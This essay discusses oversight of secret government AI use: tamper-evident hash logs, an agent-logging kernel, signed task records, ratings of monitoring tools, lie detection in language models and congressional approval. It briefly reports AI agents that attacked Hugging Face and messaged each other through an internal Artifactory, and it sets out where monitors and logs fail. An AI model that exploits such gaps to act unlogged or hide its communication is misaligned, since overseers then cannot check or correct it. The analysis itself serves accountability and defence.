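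Automated flags reduce how much reviewers have to read. A program on the classified network could scan every session and alert a court or a congressional committee, as Forethought proposes. The first alert might give only the category and seriousness of the problem, and the judge could then ask for the text. A court is better suited to deciding whether one search was legal, while a committee can change the law or cut a budget if it sees the same abuse repeatedly. An outside body should approve the program's rules, because an agency that wrote its own could leave out abuses it didn't want to report. False alarms would still take up much of the reviewers' time.

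Investigators could also leave the log sealed until something gave them a reason to open it, such as a colleague's complaint. This would reassure analysts who don't want an inspector reading their half-formed ideas. Someone outside the agency would have to decide whether the reason was good enough. The agency would also have to keep the log long enough for a reason to emerge. That took about seven months for one of the break-ins at Anthropic.

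### What the public can learn

Delayed declassification lets the public judge secret work once the secrets have lost their value. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information made declassification after 25 years the default for historically valuable records, with exceptions. That helps historians but does little to deter misuse, since an analyst who abused a model at 40 would be 65 before the public could read about it. Agencies may also delete most AI logs long before then, because the National Archives doesn't automatically treat them as federal records.

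An agency could publish totals much sooner, including how many sessions it logged, how many it reviewed, how many broke the rules and how many people it punished. A yearly total for a whole agency reveals little about any operation, but a weekly total for one unit might reveal that the unit was preparing one. The FBI's published search figures left out uses of a filter that nobody was counting, so any agency that publishes totals should also tell the public, or at least Congress, how many of its AI systems keep no log.

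### Making deletion visible

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes or deletions even if they don't trust the organisation that keeps it. The log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash or fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing one comma produces a completely different one.

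Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it. As a simplified example, suppose the log lists how many prompts an analyst sent on three days: 12, 30 and 25. Starting from 0, the system calculates each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
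| 30 | 12 × 7 + 30 = 114 | 14 |
| 25 | 14 × 7 + 25 = 123 | 23 |

The agency then lodges the last fingerprint, 23, with an outside body such as a court, which writes down the number and the date.

Months later, someone at the agency changes the second entry from 30 to 3. The second fingerprint becomes 87 (84 + 3), and the third becomes 34, because 87 × 7 + 25 = 634. An inspector who recalculates the fingerprints gets 34, but the court has 23, so she knows the log has changed. If the person had deleted the second entry, the inspector would have got 09.

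The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the third entry to 14 as well would bring the last fingerprint back to 23. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute text with the same fingerprint.

The outside body is essential because an agency that kept all the fingerprints itself could change an entry and recalculate everything after it. Even with an outside body, the agency could rewrite anything it had added since it last lodged a fingerprint, so it should lodge one often, perhaps every hour. It should do this at fixed times, because lodging one after every session would show how busy it was. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing if each entry includes some random data. Without that data, an outsider could guess the contents of a short entry and check the guess against the fingerprint.

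Checking one old entry in a chain means recalculating everything after it, which is slow and may expose other secrets. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The agency fingerprints each entry separately, pairs up the fingerprints and calculates a new fingerprint from each pair. It repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, is left, then lodges it.

Suppose the log has 1,048,576 entries, which is 2²⁰. Each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints, so it takes 20 rounds to reach the root. To prove that one entry belongs to the log, the agency supplies the partner fingerprint from each round. The inspector combines the entry's own fingerprint with those 20 in order and checks that the result matches the root. An agency could therefore show a judge one session and prove that it came from the sealed log, without showing the others.

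A tamper-evident log can show that an entry was later deleted, but not that someone used the system without recording it. If the FBI had kept its search log in a hash tree, the tree would have shown no sign of a problem while staff used the filter that logged nothing. The method also can't restore a deleted entry or show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

### A log for agents on a personal computer

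Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their computers. Zhang built a program, PunkGo, that keeps such a record in a hash tree. Its trusted core, or kernel, records which agent acted, what it acted on, when, and whether it observed, created, changed or ran something. The kernel also limits what each agent may act on and how much it may do. It can hold a risky action until a person approves it, and it logs both the request and the answer.

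Zhang ran five small tests on a desktop computer:

- **Tampering:** Zhang logged five actions, then changed the third directly in the database. Its fingerprint no longer matched.
- **Completeness:** The log contained all 15 permitted actions, and the kernel blocked five forbidden ones.
- **Proof:** A separate program confirmed that ten entries belonged to the log.
- **Permissions:** The kernel gave the right answer in seven cases, such as an agent trying to write outside its folder.
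- **Budgets:** An agent with a budget of 100 made six changes at 15 each, and the kernel refused the seventh.

The kernel could log about 400 actions a second, and a proof from a log of 10,000 entries needed 14 fingerprints. But Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because the program loaded every stored fingerprint each time it added one. Zhang thinks this can be fixed, but an agency with millions of sessions would need the fix before using the kernel.

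PunkGo relies on the kernel and the hardware being trustworthy, so it doesn't protect the log from an administrator who fully controls the computer. That is reasonable on a home computer, where the owner wants an accurate record of what the agents did, but on a classified network the administrator works for the agency under inspection. PunkGo can export its root for an outside body to keep, but currently nobody else holds a copy.

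The kernel also records what agents claim to have done, without checking whether they did it. By default, it doesn't record forbidden actions that it blocks. An inspector would want to see those blocked attempts, just as she would want to see the refused search requests that the FBI doesn't record.

### A signed record for each finished task

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, link a finished piece of work to the AI sessions that produced it. Their main example is a code change. Each session log contains the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls with their results, and its replies. It can also show which model the user requested and which model answered.

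When the work is finished, the system writes a statement that lists the sessions with a fingerprint of each log. The statement must name the person accountable for the work and record how the work ended and when it started and finished. It may also name human reviewers. The system then signs the statement with a secret key, so any later edit invalidates the signature.

Before the code goes into use, a separate program checks the signature and the fingerprints. If a record is missing or doesn't match, the program blocks the release, which partly addresses the problem of unrecorded use. The same check could apply to the HALO Act's records of target selection, with a signed statement linking each decision to the prompts behind it. But an analyst who compiled a private file on a senator's staff wouldn't submit it for approval, so the check would never run.

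Kainan and Hershman describe the system's parts and give example records, but don't report testing it in operation. They work for JFrog, which sells the kind of storage software the design needs. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or true, and that signing a file doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. The design assumes that the program collecting the logs can be trusted and that agents can't reach the log store or the signing key. Keeping agents out takes care. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages through an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory.

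### How ready the tools are

Ansari rated how close various tools are to practical use. Six of the tools monitor what an AI service does, and seven help verify that the information about it is accurate. "Currently deployable" means a major company already uses the underlying technology. "Near-term" means roughly two to three years away, and "requires R&D" means roughly five to ten.

| Tool | Readiness | Against a highly capable state that runs the model |
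|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | |
| Counting tokens in each request | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Classifying work by which parts of a model it activates | Near-term | Inadequate |
| Counting reasoning tokens and reused text separately | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Tracking which region served a request | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Identifying accounts and tracing their requests | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
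| Measuring power and cost per request | Speculative | Inadequate |
| **Verification** | | |
| Certifying that a model ran in a protected part of a computer | Near-term | Partial |
| Proving mathematically which model gave an answer | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
| Attaching a hardware certificate to each answer | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
| Signing tool calls and reasoning | Currently deployable | Partial |
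| Reporting the results of capability tests | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Logging the sources a model retrieved | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Showing a model's written reasoning | Currently deployable | Inadequate |

The readiness ratings don't measure how trustworthy a tool is. For example, companies already sign some tool calls, but only the provider can check the signatures. An inspector would need signatures she could check herself, which no company in the study offers. A second rater independently scored seven tools for readiness, agreed with Ansari on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

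The most useful tools for recording secret work may be the least ready for use. A mathematical proof could show an inspector that an agency had used an approved model, without revealing the prompt. Such proofs are already possible for small models, but computing them for frontier models is far too slow and expensive.

Ansari also rated seven tools for restricting or stopping use. Across all 20 tools, he judged 17 inadequate against a highly capable state deployer and three partial. Two of the partial tools are in the table, and the third is a limit on how many requests a customer can make. A democratic government's own agency is not necessarily such an opponent, since many of its staff will want to follow the law. But the ratings are a good reason not to rely on technology alone if senior officials might want to hide something.

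### What institutions have to supply

Logs cannot reveal that an agency also runs a second system that keeps no logs. To find that system, an inspector needs the legal power to enter the building, ask what each machine does and check the answers against purchase records. The inspector would also need protection from being fired over embarrassing findings, and employees who could safely say where to look.

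She could also compare the AI log with records from other systems. If a database recorded 500 searches by the AI model but the model's log shows 480, the agency should have to explain the other 20. Zhang suggests a similar comparison between the actions an agent reports and those the operating system recorded, but hasn't built it.

The law would have to make officials use the logged system for official work. It would also have to require someone to act on what the log reveals, which no rule at OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. Finally, it would have to specify who can suspend a system when the head of the agency wants to keep it running.

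### What reviewers need besides the log

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested how much auditors gained from seeing inside a model, asking it more questions or using more computing power. How much each helped depended on what the auditors wanted to know.

Auditors could estimate whether a simple model treated two groups differently mainly by asking it more questions, and seeing inside the model added little. But if the developer secretly gave an auditor the answer to a different question, an auditor who saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess whether this had happened, however many answers she collected. Seeing the model's internal calculations helped her detect the switch.

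The third experiment tested whether auditors could detect lies by four language models. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors and scored them on how well they separated lies from honest replies, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, a detector trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internal calculations scored 0.90. With access to one layer of those calculations, a detector scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000.

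These detectors were much worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lies. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. An inspector could use such a detector to decide which sessions to read first, but shouldn't treat its result as proof that a model had lied.

A log of prompts and answers doesn't contain the model's internal calculations, so the researchers in the experiment recovered them by running saved conversations through the same models again. An agency that wanted inspectors to be able to do this would have to keep a copy of each model version for as long as it kept the logs. The inspectors would also need secure computers powerful enough to run the models.

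Goyal and colleagues list deployment logs among the resources future studies should test, so they can't say how much a good log would make up for poor access to the model. They also report that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to stick to seven agreed questions and couldn't question the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The incident hadn't triggered California's reporting law, which covers only narrowly defined critical incidents. An inspector of secret government work would need a legal right to choose her own questions, because an agency might never invite her in.

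### Approval by Congress in advance

Even a well-equipped reviewer usually examines a system only after an agency has started using it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress approve certain uses of AI before they begin, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. LawAI argues that if a few AI systems can do the work of a whole department, the choice of system matters at least as much as the choice of department head.

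Congress would name some "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI from them by default. The article's main candidates are criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments inside the United States. To use AI for one of these, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards and test results, who could use it and for what. Congress could amend the proposal and then pass an ordinary law allowing that system. Government employees who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

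LawAI gives the example of an AI system that would combine intelligence, commercially bought data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find possible crimes, then obtain warrants and recommend people for prosecution. It might find thousands of real crimes, but a president could point it only at his opponents. They would struggle to prove in court that he had singled them out, so LawAI wants safeguards in place before such a system is used.

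Congress would not need to vote separately on every AI system. It could approve narrow systems as a class and let agencies develop and test new ones. It could also allow routine changes to an approved system, such as security fixes, while banning riskier new uses. Agencies replace their models often, so requiring a new vote for every update would leave them with old software.

Congress could also attach conditions to its approval. LawAI suggests expiry dates, regular reports, and a clause that cancels the approval if the agency breaks the rules. Another condition could be a tamper-evident use log. An agency that switched off its log would then lose the right to use the system, which would give officials a much stronger reason to keep the log running than an auditor's complaint would.

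Members of Congress would need experts to judge these proposals. LawAI proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. The office would also have staff with security clearances and secure computers for reviewing classified proposals. The executive branch would supply much of the test data, and the office would need to recognize poorly designed tests.

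LawAI accepts that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked. Under a default ban, deadlock like the one that let Section 702 lapse would keep useful systems out of service, and the agencies would blame Congress for the next attack they missed. Enacting the ban would also require either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and the White House currently wants agencies to adopt frontier models faster.

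The proposal would not cover much military and foreign intelligence work, since its examples are mostly domestic. Congress would also have to find out about any system that an agency used without permission. The penalties for companies might help, because they would give vendors a reason to ask how a model would be used before delivering it. But after delivery, Congress would depend on the agency's own staff and inspectors to notice a forbidden use.
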